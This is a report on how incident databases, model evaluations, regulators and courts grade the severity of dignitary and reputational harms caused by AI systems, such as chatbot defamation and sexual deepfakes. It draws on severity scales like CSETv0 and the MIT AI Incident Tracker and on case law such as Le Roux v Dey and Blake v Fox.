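# Measuring the severity of dignitary and reputational harms in AI incidents

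## What dignitary and reputational harms are, and who grades them

Dignitary harm comes from treating a person as having lower worth, for example by humiliating, degrading or sexually exposing them. Reputational harm is a loss of other people's esteem. AI systems can cause both. For example, a chatbot might falsely tell a user that a local accountant went to prison for fraud. An office worker might use an image generator to put a colleague's face on a naked body. A photo-sorting program might label someone's portrait with an insult.

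People who record such incidents, or test models for them, have to judge their severity, and they often disagree about whether any harm occurred. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) draws on about 100 AI incidents that annotators at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had coded. The annotators agreed most about deaths and less often about intangible harm, meaning harm that an outsider cannot directly observe.

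Lawyers have worked on these injuries for much longer. In a review for the online law journal Jotwell of an article by Kenneth Abraham and G. Edward White, Gregory Keating lists the civil wrongs that American lawyers group together as "dignitary torts": offensive touching, defamation, false imprisonment, the deliberate infliction of emotional distress and four kinds of invasion of privacy. He calls the heading a convenient pigeonhole. The category holds together poorly, partly because "dignity" can mean either high rank or the equal worth of every human being. A grader has to choose between these meanings, because if dignity meant rank, the same insult would do more harm to a judge than to a cleaner. The definition at the start of this section is based on equal worth.

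### Standing, treatment and distress

A sexual deepfake can change what colleagues think of the woman in it. It degrades her whatever they think, and it may also make her miserable. We can distinguish a person's standing (what others think of them), their treatment (how degrading the conduct towards them was) and their distress (what they felt). Reputational harm is a loss of standing, dignitary harm is degrading treatment, and distress often accompanies either.

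Existing definitions tend to combine disrespectful treatment with its effects on the victim. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) sorts harms into nine types and sixty-nine sub-types. One sub-type, "dignity loss", covers both a loss of value that the victim perceives and disrespect that others show, with public stigma among the results. Two annotators could apply this label to the same incident, one because of an insult and the other because of a ruined reputation. *Re-Imagining the Dignitary Torts* (Sugarman and Boucher, 2019) describes dignitary wrongs as emotional distress from an attack on one's dignity, so the treatment is the cause and the distress is the injury.

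That account does not easily cover victims who feel no distress. In *Representative Claimants v MGN Ltd*, which reached the Court of Appeal in 2015, journalists at the Mirror newspapers had intercepted the voicemail of eight people. The publisher argued that damages should cover distress only. The trial judge, Mr Justice Mann, disagreed, because a person who suffered no distress, or who died before discovering the wrong, would then receive nothing. He cited earlier cases in which English courts had awarded substantial damages over photographs of a child who had felt no distress. These cases are not a perfect match, because an invasion of privacy need not be degrading. But the same reasoning applies to a sexual fake that its subject never sees, because someone has used her as a sexual object whether or not she knows about it.

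A person's standing can also fall when nobody has humiliated them and there is no distress to measure. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to summarise online information about job applicants, and the system confuses two surgeons with the same name. Its neutrally worded summary attributes one surgeon's poor results to the other, who is competent. The hospital never calls the competent surgeon, who never learns why, and the people who read the summary now think less of that surgeon.

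The American Law Institute's *§ 103. Battery* (2015), a draft restatement of American law on offensive touching, has a useful rule for distress without degradation. Proof that someone felt offended is not enough; the contact must offend "a reasonable sense of personal dignity". In one illustration, a lawyer who wants to finish a private conversation gently pushes a door shut against a paralegal coming in with papers. This is rude but not an offensive battery, however badly an ordinary paralegal might take it. Hoffmann and Frase describe a comparable AI case. In October 2020 an automatic camera at a Scottish football club kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call this an inconvenience, while others would say that the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress and therefore harm. Grading distress, degradation and reputational damage separately greatly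 reduces this disagreement. The referee may have felt some distress, but there was little or no degrading treatment, and it is hard to see why anyone would have thought less of him.

Not everyone accepts that treatment and standing can be separated so easily. In *Le Roux and Others v Dey* (2011), the judges of the Constitutional Court of South Africa disagreed over a crude fake image. A pupil had pasted the faces of his school's principal and deputy principal, Louis Dey, onto a photograph of two naked men, with the school crest over their genitals. The image spread by phone and hung on a noticeboard for half an hour. Dey sued for defamation, which concerns the respect of others, and for injury to dignity, which in South African common law concerns a person's own sense of worth. For the dignity claim to succeed, the person must in fact feel insulted, and a reasonable person would have to feel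 insulted by the same conduct. In this report's terms, the first test is for distress and the second is for treatment.

Six judges held that the image lowered Dey in the eyes of a reasonable viewer by making him ridiculous. Two disagreed, reasoning that everyone at the school knew Dey and could see a clumsy prank, so viewers would think less of the pupils rather than of him. They held that he should still win on dignity because the insult was real. The other two would have dismissed both claims.

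Acting Judge Brand, who wrote for the six, thought the middle position incoherent. He argued that if a reasonable viewer sees no humiliation in the picture, a reasonable person in Dey's place would have no reason to feel humiliated, and if the viewer does see humiliation, Dey has lost esteem and the picture defames him. The argument is good for public ridicule, where the audience's laughter is both the insult and the loss of respect. It is weaker in other cases, such as a fake image that stays on its maker's computer and has no audience. A viewer can also see that someone has humiliated a woman and feel only sympathy for her. The treatment was then grave, but her standing is intact.

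Dey's testimony shows why the components need separate proof. He said that most of the children now saw him as a laughing stock and that he had lost their respect. This is strong evidence of his distress, but only weak evidence of what two thousand pupils thought.

The overlap creates a risk of counting one injury twice. According to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory, the claimants against the Mirror's publisher argued for three kinds of loss: privacy or autonomy, injured feelings, and "dignity or standing". Mann was willing to compensate more than distress, but WLR Daily's *Gulati v MGN Ltd* (2015), a short law report of his ruling, records that a sum for dignity or standing was due only so far as the sum for distress had not already covered it. A grader who scores the same humiliation as both treatment and distress needs a similar rule. Even within defamation law, scholars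 have not settled how the two interests relate. Arbel (2024), in *A Social Status Theory of Defamation Law*, describes protecting dignity as the orthodox purpose of that law and argues that the law also helps to maintain the distribution of social status.

### Severity, blame, likelihood and cost

Severity is how bad the harm was for those who suffered it, and it is most easily confused with blame. The South African court cut Dey's award from R45,000 to R25,000, and Brand gave as reasons that the defendants were schoolchildren and had already been punished. He added that the punishment had partly vindicated Dey in the eyes of the school. The vindication bears on severity because it may have repaired some of Dey's standing, but the defendants' age does not, since a fake made by a fifteen-year-old can hurt as much as one made by an adult. A court may properly consider both when setting an award,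 but a grader who uses the award to measure harm will also be including the court's leniency towards the defendants.

Motive can still affect severity if the victim learns of it. The American Law Institute's draft does not require a highly culpable motive, so a practical joker who honestly expects the victim to laugh can be liable. According to a note to the draft, where motive does affect how offensive a contact was, it does so only if the victim becomes aware of it. If the woman in the fake knows that a colleague made it out of contempt, that may well make it worse for her, but contempt she never hears of adds to the colleague's guilt without adding to her distress. With AI systems, harm and blame often differ widely, because a model's error can produce a false accusation without malice on anyone's part.

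Likelihood is a component of risk. Hoffmann and Frase distinguish a harm event, in which harm definitely occurred, from a harm issue, in which it reasonably could have. When they adapted their scheme to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, they dropped this distinction for intangible harms because it was unclear and the reports seldom had enough detail to apply it. Abercrombie and colleagues keep the distinction, and count a harm as actual only when public sources explicitly state that it happened. A victim who never speaks to a reporter may therefore be recorded as only potentially harmed.

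Financial loss should be recorded separately from dignitary and reputational harm. Hoffmann and Frase classify it as tangible harm, which can result from intangible harm but is distinct from it. Their example is a Dutch Tax Authority system that wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. They record the resulting debt as financial loss and the heavier targeting of immigrant families as disparate treatment. Neither entry covers the harm of being wrongly regarded as a cheat. A lost job can be good evidence that an employer believed an accusation, but the lost salary should not determine the severity grade, because the same lie would then be graded as more severe for a banker than for a caretaker.

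### Who needs a grade

The editor of an incident database wants to see trends. Hoffmann and Frase write that such records can help policymakers set priorities and let companies look up the harms that similar technology has caused. Over hundreds of incidents, careless grades that are too high or too low largely cancel out, but a change in grading standards distorts the trend. If this year's editors grade sexual fakes one level higher than their predecessors did, the chart will show a worsening that didn't happen.

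An evaluator who tests a model before release usually has no actual victim to consider, so they grade the harm that each output would probably do to a real person. The grades are used to decide which failures to fix first, so they need to put the failures in the right order. An evaluator who grades every failure one level too low will still rank them correctly, provided the scale has a lower level for the mildest failures.

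The same habit would be a serious fault in a regulator's office, which has to decide whether a case meets a threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems have to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks, accountability and quick action among the aims. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not mention humiliation or lost reputation. A provider whose system has falsely called someone a criminal would probably have to work out whether that infringes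 a fundamental right, and DLA Piper notes that many of the Act's terms are vague or have no definition. Grades used for this purpose have to be accurate near the threshold, but how far above it a case lies matters much less.

A court has to set a sum for one person. Mann's awards to the eight voicemail claimants ran from £72,500 to £260,250, and a four-level scale might well have put all eight on its top level. A court needs more than a ranking, because awarding £40,000 instead of £20,000 implies something about how much worse the harm was. Errors also don't cancel out across claimants, since overpaying one does not make up for underpaying another. Mann heard the claimants describe their distress in the witness box, while a database editor may have only two news articles. A grade based on those articles can be good enough for a chart of several hundred incidents but not for setting compensation.

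### Ordinal scales, reliability and validity

Most severity grades are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no known distance between them. Suppose two graders rate the loss of standing in five invented cases from 1 (none or hardly any) to 4 (grave).

| Case | First grader | Second grader |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot tells one user that a baker was fined for fraud; the user does not believe it | 1 | 1 |
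| A photo program labels a student's portrait with an insult; friends laugh at the program | 1 | 2 |
| A chatbot states that a tutor was sacked for theft; two families leave | 3 | 3 |
| A fake nude image of a nurse circulates at work; colleagues know it is fake and side with her | 2 | 4 |
| A chatbot names a sports coach as a child abuser; most of the town believes it | 4 | 4 |

Both graders place the coach above the tutor. Neither has shown that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 1 to 2, or that two cases at level 2 add up to one at level 4. The averages, 2.2 and 2.8, look more exact than they are because they assume equal steps, while the middle grades, 2 and 3, rely only on order.

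Reliability is whether repeated gradings agree. These two graders agree on three of the five cases. That raw count overstates reliability when graders put nearly everything on the same level, and it treats their two-level disagreement about the nurse the same as their one-level disagreement about the student. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement between two graders, corrects for both problems.

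Validity is whether the grade measures what it is meant to measure. The second grader gave the nurse's case a 4 because the image was so degrading, but that is a judgement about how she was treated, and the question was about her standing. If the graders discussed their scores and the first adopted the second's grades on both disputed cases, they would agree on all five and their reliability would be perfect. The nurse's grade would still be wrong, because her colleagues think no less of her.

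Agreement is much the easier of the two to check. Abercrombie and colleagues computed Krippendorff's alpha, another agreement score, on which 1 is perfect, for more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents between February and April 2024. They revised their definitions where annotators disagreed. However, the annotators were choosing categories of harm, not levels of severity. They also all belonged to the group writing the taxonomy, and people who have argued over a definition for months may agree about it for reasons that aren't in the written text.

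## How incident databases and model evaluations grade these harms now

The best-known public databases of AI failures do not grade severity in their own records. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, compared the fields of the AI Incident Database with those of AIAAIC, a similar repository, and found none for severity in either. AIAAIC had a field for reputational harm but grouped it with operational and financial harms as "internal", which suggests that it covered harm to the organisation running the system, not to a person whom the system had falsely accused. Outside groups grade severity for the AI Incident Database by attaching their own classifications to its reports.

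### The first scale: CSETv0

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) produced the first of these scales in 2021 and applied it to 100 incidents. Two annotators classified each incident independently, and colleagues reviewed their work. The scale has five levels, and its definitions are still online as the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*. Every level above the lowest also covers harm that nearly happened.

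| Level | Harm to people's bodies | Harm to other interests |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None mentioned | Minor inconvenience or expense, easily remedied |
| Minor | None mentioned | Limited damage to property, social stability, the political system or civil liberties |
| Moderate | Injury short of death | Material effect on financial, property, social or political interests, or on civil liberties |
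| Severe | Grave injury to, or death of, a small number of people | Significant disruption of those interests across at least a region or a nation |
| Critical | Many deaths | Serious disruption of financial, property, social or political interests, nationally or globally |

In the last section's example, a nurse's colleagues pass round a fake nude image of her, but they know it is fake and side with her. "Negligible" is wrong because nobody can easily remedy the harm once the image is on other people's phones. "Minor" fits only if the annotator treats the image as limited damage to her civil liberties. An annotator could reach "moderate" by counting her dignity among "social interests", or by reading "injured" to include psychological injury, but the wording doesn't clearly support either reading, so two careful annotators could easily differ by a level.

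Her case can hardly be rated higher than that. One death is enough for a "severe" rating in the left-hand column, while the right-hand column requires disruption across a region. One person's humiliation, however extreme, is rated "moderate" at most unless the annotator is willing to call it a grave injury.

The scale also mixes severity with likelihood. A fake that its maker deleted before sending could get the same grade as one that circulated around a hospital, because the scale counts narrowly avoided material effects the same as actual ones. The form had a separate field for near misses, but in 44 of the 100 incidents annotators could not tell whether harm had occurred.

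Annotators graded 46 incidents negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and 6 severe, and marked 16 as unclear. The severity levels did not describe psychological harm, which annotators recorded in 18 incidents, compared with 17 for physical harm and 12 for financial harm.

### Tangible and intangible harm

Hoffmann and Frase's 2023 framework, CSET's second attempt, sorts harms into tangible and intangible before anyone grades them. It gives deepfake pornography as an example of intangible harm because the victim suffers psychological and reputational harm.

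Yet the framework's standard categories include neither psychological nor reputational harm, though Hoffmann and Frase mention that users could add both. When CSET adapted the framework to the AI Incident Database, it recorded three intangible harms: detrimental content such as hate speech and misinformation, differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, and harm to rights or democratic norms. These were frequent in the database and interested policymakers, and annotators could establish them with reasonable certainty. This is a sensible way to get clean data, but it puts the nurse's case under "detrimental content", which describes the image without recording how it affected her.

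The framework left severity and spread to future work, and Hoffmann and Frase noted that research into measures was still going on, "in particular for intangible harm". The later annotation form, which the AI Incident Database publishes, includes a "tangible harm level", but the levels separate harm that happened from near misses and harm that might happen, and don't measure how bad the harm was. For rights, the form records only whether a violation occurred, so a sexual deepfake gets a yes or no, while even a scraped knee gets a level because it counts as tangible harm.

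Hand annotation also covered only part of the collection. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues) reports that 214 of more than 750 incidents had classifications under the later CSET scheme.

### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to grade severity, so it can grade every incident. It now covers 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original version. The model, then the latest version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, first read all the reports on an incident, summarised them and listed the harms they mentioned under fixed categories. In a separate request, it rated the severity of the harm in each category, using only the structured list of harms because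 commentary in the original reports had contributed to wrong ratings. The tool stored a short justification for every decision so that a person could trace odd ones.

Withholding the reports from the second step probably keeps a journalist's indignation out of the grade, but it can also leave out details needed to grade dignitary harm. How badly a false accusation damages someone depends, for example, on who read it and whether they believed it. If the first step summarizes the reports as "chatbot falsely accused a coach of abuse", the second step can't recover those details.

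Mylius built the ratings on ten categories adapted from CSET's work. Five are tangible: bodily harm, lost money, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The other five cover privacy, democratic norms, human or civil rights, unequal treatment of groups, and toxic or malicious content. Each category is rated from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The current version, described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, has thirteen categories, adding psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

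These additions help. Distress now has its own category, psychological harm, and the category for child sexual abuse covers one of the gravest kinds of degrading treatment. But graders still have to file the sexual degradation of an adult under malicious content, rights or privacy, and no category is named for reputation. In the last section's example, a hospital never calls a competent surgeon because an AI summary confused two people with the same name. The surgeon feels no distress, and the summary contains nothing toxic. "Epistemic harm", if it means damage to what people know, would cover the hospital's mistaken belief, but that is a harm to the hospital. To record the surgeon's lost standing, a grader would have to try "human or civil rights", and other graders might choose differently.

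The lowest grade, "negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being graded. A 1 for psychological harm may therefore mean that the victim was little affected, or that no reporter asked. The grade doesn't distinguish between the two, which is a problem for harms that victims often keep to themselves.

This ambiguity has already affected research. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed 1,498 incidents from a June 2026 export of the Tracker. The export had three ratings for each of the original ten categories, covering direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents were rated 1 and only ten were rated 5. The researchers used an extension of the Gini index, a measure of income inequality, to calculate how unevenly each category's incidents were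 spread over the five levels. Environmental harm scored highest at 0.461 and malicious content lowest at 0.359. Giudici and colleagues suggested that the high-scoring categories might deserve closer examination.

Giudici and colleagues' formula gives 0.462 when every incident has the same rating. Environmental harm scores almost exactly that because most AI incidents do not affect the environment, so nearly all have an environmental rating of 1. Malicious content scores lowest because its ratings vary, which happens when a fair number of incidents do some harm of that type. The researchers warn that a high index does not by itself mean greater severity, but anyone who used the ranking to set priorities would look last at the category that probably includes many sexual fakes and insults. The researchers' other measure tracks how far ratings lean towards the top of the scale, and malicious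 content ranks first on it for direct harm.

### What the levels ask for

Mylius describes the Tracker's criteria as quantifiable. The five-level scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on CSET's framework and on Mylius, shows what this can involve. In the study, 272 experts used the scale to rate how much harm 24 kinds of AI risk would do over five years. "Substantial" harm, the middle level, means 1 to 99 casualties or a financial loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" harm extends to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" harm means more deaths than that or a loss above $100 billion. For intangible harms, the top level is civilisational, with "global democratic collapse" as one example.

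These thresholds suit forecasts about the whole world, and the Tracker may not use the same ones. But they show a problem with using one scale for every kind of harm. The scale defines levels of death and financial loss with numbers, but describes harm to dignity and rights with adjectives that get stronger as more people are affected, so it has no level that fits the humiliation of one person. Saeri and colleagues concede that the levels may not be equivalent across types of harm, and that experts may have concentrated on whichever type was easiest to quantify. One expert's comment on unfair discrimination supports this. The expert argued that practical safeguards could not bring the toll below 100 lives in five years and would struggle to keep the cost under $20 billion a year, but did not include the harm of being treated as a lesser person.

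Mylius likewise does not claim that levels are equivalent across categories. A 3 for privacy is not necessarily as bad as a 3 for property damage, so the scale was not designed for sorting incidents by their highest rating in any category.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure they had designed for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. The procedure sets its severity threshold at level 4 ("severe"), and they tried it on ten incidents. One was a real case of sexual degradation in which thousands of people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others, some of them minors, without consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. Under the scale's quantified descriptions of each level, the incident reached level 3 in several categories but no higher in any, and the scale had no rule for combining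 categories. Gomez and colleagues attribute the incident's failure to reach level 4 to the descriptions, which do not cover distress, emotional dependence or "dignity violation".

The paper is not quite consistent on this case. It also reports that the incident did pass the severity test once the researchers assessed the images as a single cluster, and it rates the cluster at level 4 or 5. The written levels could not have produced that higher rating, so it seems to rest on the researchers' judgement that the harm was obviously severe. Most people would share that judgement, but a less confident team using the same scale might have stopped at 3.

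### How well the Tracker's ratings hold up

Based on early spot checks, Mylius estimated in 2025 that about 20% of incidents might have a severity rating that differs by 1 or 2 points, on a five-level scale, from the one a human reader would give. These gaps were more common in qualitative categories than in those with numbers to count. A few were much wider, in some cases because the source reports were thin or contradictory.

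The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more systematic test, a pilot on ten incidents. These included one from each of the seven risk domains in MIT's classification and a second from each of the three most common domains. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports separately, following the same instructions as the model and using no outside knowledge. Each rated the severity of ten types of harm in every incident, giving 100 pairs of ratings. They also classified the incidents in four other ways, such as by cause and by risk level under the EU's AI Act. They then discussed their differences and agreed on an answer for each item.

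Before that discussion, the two reviewers' agreement on severity was 0.31 on weighted kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A score of 0.31 is usually labelled "fair", the second-lowest band above zero. They reached 0.56 on the AI Act's risk levels. The MIT AI Risk Initiative attributes the disagreements to differences in the reviewers' experience, incomplete reports and categories that require judgement.

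The team then compared eight language models with the consensus: four from Anthropic (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), OpenAI's GPT 5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The Tracker was using Sonnet 4. With the original instructions, several models scored above 0.31 on severity, and Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 scored highest. The models did much worse on the AI Act levels, where four agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. After the team added five clarifications to the instructions, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human figure on all five classifications. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5.

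The Tracker's website now describes the tool's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to the agreement between two independent experts. That is a low standard for severity. The comparison is also uneven, because the models were compared with a consensus and each reviewer with another individual. A consensus is probably easier to match than one person's first impressions, since discussion removes some slips and idiosyncrasies. Comparing each model with each reviewer's original ratings would have been fairer.

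The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that two reviewers and ten incidents make a small sample. Since the team had refined the instructions on those same ten incidents, it plans to hold back a fresh set for later checks. The evidence is even weaker for dignitary harm. The agreement score of 0.31 pools all ten types of harm, so it could mask good agreement on injuries and poor agreement on rights, a pattern the spot checks would suggest. Psychological harm was not among the ten types. The ten incidents were also spread over seven domains, so few can have involved humiliation or false accusation.

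### Official definitions of a serious incident

Governments have mostly asked a simpler question, which is whether an incident is serious enough to report. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out the answer that member countries of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, had discussed. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm of one of four kinds:

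- injury or harm to health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violation of human rights, or breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The accompanying notes classify harm to a person's reputation under rights, psychological harm under health, and harm to an organisation's reputation under property. This improves on the Tracker in one respect, because it gives personal reputation a category. It also separates distress from damage to standing, though apparently by accident.

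An incident is serious if it causes a death, or if the harm to health, disruption, violation or damage is itself serious. Perset and Aranda do not define "serious". They regard it as highly dependent on context and expect each jurisdiction to set its own threshold. They list dimensions that a future framework could use, including reversibility and whether the effects accumulate, but give no thresholds for them.

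The EU AI Act's definition, set out in the last section, has almost the same four parts as the OECD's. The OECD text requires a violation of rights to be serious, but the Act counts any infringement of the EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Read literally, the Act would therefore treat a trivial infringement as a serious incident, but not a devastating humiliation that breached no such obligation and did no serious harm to health. A severity grade for the humiliation would not determine whether it counted.

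Gomez and colleagues think this part of the definition is barely testable in practice. A provider would have to list every relevant obligation, work out what infringes each one, and then find signs of infringement in its own data. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, is much easier to apply. Gomez and colleagues cite its thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Humiliation, however severe, doesn't count toward either threshold.

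### Severity in model evaluations

The scales used to evaluate models before release can have the same gap, even though grading should be easier when evaluators can examine the output itself instead of relying on news reports. *Safe for Whom?* (2025), an evaluation of how safe language models are for real users, rates the severity of potential harm from 1 to 7. It scores safeguards separately so that a model's warnings do not hide how bad the outcome could be. It places small financial losses at level 2, credit damage at level 4, job loss and major debt at level 5, bankruptcy and serious injury at level 6, and death or complete financial ruin at level 7.

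Suppose a chatbot falsely tells parents that a sports coach abused children. If the club dismisses the coach, the case fits level 5. If he keeps his job but half the town stops speaking to him, the nearest wording is "noticeable negative impact" at level 3 or "meaningful harm with recovery possible" at level 4, though the examples at those levels are about money and housing. An evaluator might instead call it "irreversible life destruction" and rate it 7. Ratings for the same accusation could therefore differ by four levels, and the easiest way to choose between them is to ask whether the coach lost his job. The scale also focuses on users, but the person a chatbot defames is usually not the user.

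Many evaluators prefer to mark each answer as a pass or a fail rather than assign severity levels. This is quicker and causes fewer arguments, and for some content it is enough. A developer doesn't need to know how degrading a sexual image of a real child is to decide that the model must not produce it. Pass or fail is less adequate for false statements about people, which range from trivial to ruinous. If two models each fail 5 prompts out of 100, one by inventing parking fines for five bakers and the other by falsely naming five coaches as child abusers, both score 95%, and the developer can't tell from the scores which model to fix first.

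## How courts and tribunals set sums for humiliation and lost reputation

A court that finds for a defamed or humiliated person has to set a sum of money. Lawyers call this general damages, meaning compensation for harm that has no market price, such as hurt feelings or lost reputation. Some legal systems publish bands, which are ranges of sums for cases of similar seriousness. Elsewhere, judges compare the case with earlier awards, juries choose a figure themselves, or a statute fixes or limits the sum.

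Awards also differ in what they cover. Some compensate for distress alone, others also compensate for lost reputation, and many include money unrelated to the victim's harm, such as a sum meant to punish the defendant. A grader who wants to use an award to judge severity has to separate these components first.

### Published bands

British employment tribunals hear workers' claims of discrimination by their employers, including sexual and racial harassment. A tribunal can award compensation for lost pay and for "injury to feelings", which essentially means distress.

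In *Vento v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2002), the Court of Appeal set three bands for tribunals to use when making awards for injury to feelings. A tribunal had awarded a probationary constable £50,000 for injury to feelings after the force discriminated against her and dismissed her. The Court of Appeal cut this to £18,000. The tribunals' presidents now update the bands every year. The Employment Tribunals' *Employment Tribunal awards for injury to feelings and psychiatric injury* (2026) gives the bands for claims presented on or after 6 April 2026.

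| Band | Range | Cases it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | £1,300 to £12,600 | Less serious |
| Middle | £12,600 to £37,700 | Those that do not merit the upper band |
| Upper | £37,700 to £62,900 | The most serious |
| No band | Above £62,900 | The most exceptional |

These descriptions give a tribunal little help in choosing a band. The middle band is for cases that don't belong in the upper one, but the guidance does not explain what would put them there. The 2002 judgment gave a long campaign of harassment as an example for the upper band and an isolated act for the lower. Both examples describe the employer's conduct, although the award compensates the worker for hurt feelings.

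Later decisions have dealt with this mismatch. In *Komeng v Creative Support* (2019), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that tribunals should concentrate on the effect on the claimant, not on the gravity of the employer's conduct. In *Base Childrenswear v Otshudi* (2019), it upheld a middle-band award to a photographer for a single act, her dismissal. Suppose a manager circulates a fake naked picture of an employee once, and she is too anxious to return to work for a year. A tribunal that relied on the 2002 examples might treat this as an isolated act and award £10,000, while one that looked at her injury might award £35,000.

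A tribunal first decides what the employer did and then hears how it affected the worker. It considers how long the distress lasted, whether the worker lost sleep or confidence, and whether they needed treatment. It then picks the band that fits and sets a sum within it. If it also awards money for a psychiatric injury such as depression, it has to avoid paying twice for the same suffering.

The bands meet at their edges, so borderline cases cause less trouble than they do on a severity scale. If one tribunal places a case at the top of the lower band and another places it at the bottom of the middle band, both can still award about £12,600. Two graders with the same disagreement would record different levels, and anyone reading their grades would think the cases were further apart than they are. But the bands are wide. The top of the middle band is three times its bottom, so a tribunal that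 has chosen a band still has most of the decision to make.

The presidents raise the bands in line with the Retail Prices Index. They acknowledge the index's shortcomings as a measure of inflation and say they will consider replacing it if the guidelines for personal injury awards adopt a different one. The date the worker presents the claim determines which year's bands apply. Two colleagues whom a manager insulted in the same meeting could therefore come under different bands if one filed on 5 April and the other on 6 April.

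This method of updating has also preserved the judges' choices from 2002. The original bands ended at £5,000, £15,000 and £25,000, a ratio of 1 to 3 to 5, and the 2026 bands end in almost the same ratio. Apart from inflation, the main change was a 10% rise that reached the tribunals in 2017. Judges had added it to general damages across English law to offset a reform of how claimants pay their lawyers, so it was unrelated to how much people suffer. The order of the bands reflects a considered view about which cases are worse, but the ratio looks like a choice of round numbers, so a grader should not conclude from it that the gravest humiliation is five times as bad as one at the top of the lower band.

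### Comparison with other awards

English judges set libel damages by looking at what earlier claimants received, then checking the result against the sums that courts award for physical injuries. They do not use published bands. The Court of Appeal's *Simon Blake & Ors v Laurence Fox* (2025) shows this method in unusual detail, because the judges explained why they thought the original award was twice what it should have been.

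In October 2020 the actor and political campaigner Laurence Fox announced on Twitter that he would stop shopping at Sainsbury's, which he accused of promoting racial segregation. Simon Blake, who ran a mental health organisation, and Colin Seymour, a drag performer, each called him a racist. Fox replied by calling each of them a paedophile. He had about 250,000 followers and had deleted the posts by the next morning. At trial Mrs Justice Collins Rice awarded each man £90,000.

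An English libel award compensates the claimant for lost standing and for distress, and it vindicates them by setting a figure large enough to show the public that the accusation was false. Unlike the other two purposes, vindication depends on how much convincing the public still needs at the time of the judgment. If the defendant publicly admits that he made everything up, the claimant may need less money for vindication, even though the years in which neighbours avoided them were just as bad.

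Courts usually assess loss of reputation by considering how grave the imputation was (what the statement tells an ordinary reader about the person), how many people read the statement, who they were and what position the claimant held. Collins Rice found the accusation exceptionally grave and the audience very large. She thought both men were especially vulnerable to it, partly because they had worked with children and partly because each shared a name with a convicted sex offender who would have appeared in a quick online search. She did not find that the public had widely believed the accusation, or that either man's career had suffered measurable damage.

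Lord Justice Warby accepted that Fox had seriously harmed both reputations, but he found three errors in how Collins Rice had assessed the extent of the harm. The other two judges agreed with him.

The first was that she had given Fox almost no credit for what he did afterwards. Within an hour of his first reply, Fox had posted that a false accusation of racism was as damaging as one of paedophilia. The next morning he described the exchange as one of "baseless insults", and he made the same point on the radio and in further posts over the following nine days. None of the early posts was a clear retraction or apology, but Fox had addressed them to the same followers. Warby thought any reasonable reader would have understood from them that the accusations had no basis, and that they had probably undone much of the harm.

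Collins Rice had also treated coverage in the national press as additional harm. Warby thought the coverage had mostly reduced the harm, since journalists had been sceptical about Fox's posts and had reported his explanations. A follower who read it would have been less likely to suspect the two men. Editors of an incident database could easily make the same mistake by counting news articles to measure how far an accusation spread, since many of those articles may report that the accusation is false.

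The third error, which Warby considered less important, concerned a public statement supporting Blake by Stonewall, an LGBTQ+ charity of which he was a trustee. Collins Rice reasoned that Stonewall would not have made the statement unless it thought his reputation needed defending, and she counted this as evidence of harm. Warby said that Stonewall's opinion that Blake needed defending could not prove that anyone thought less of him.

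He rejected most of Fox's other arguments. Blake and Seymour had not provoked the accusation by calling Fox a racist. They also did not have to show that readers believed the accusation, because a person's reputation already suffers if others avoid them thinking it might be true. He upheld most of the distress findings, but held that the award should not have covered the strain of facing Fox's counterclaims.

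All this explains why £90,000 was too much, but not why £45,000 was right. Warby did not say how much he deducted for any of the errors, and he accepted that there were no comparable libel awards to guide him. Collins Rice had said that her figure was broadly in line with the pattern of awards in the cases the lawyers had shown her, but many other figures could also have been broadly in line with it.

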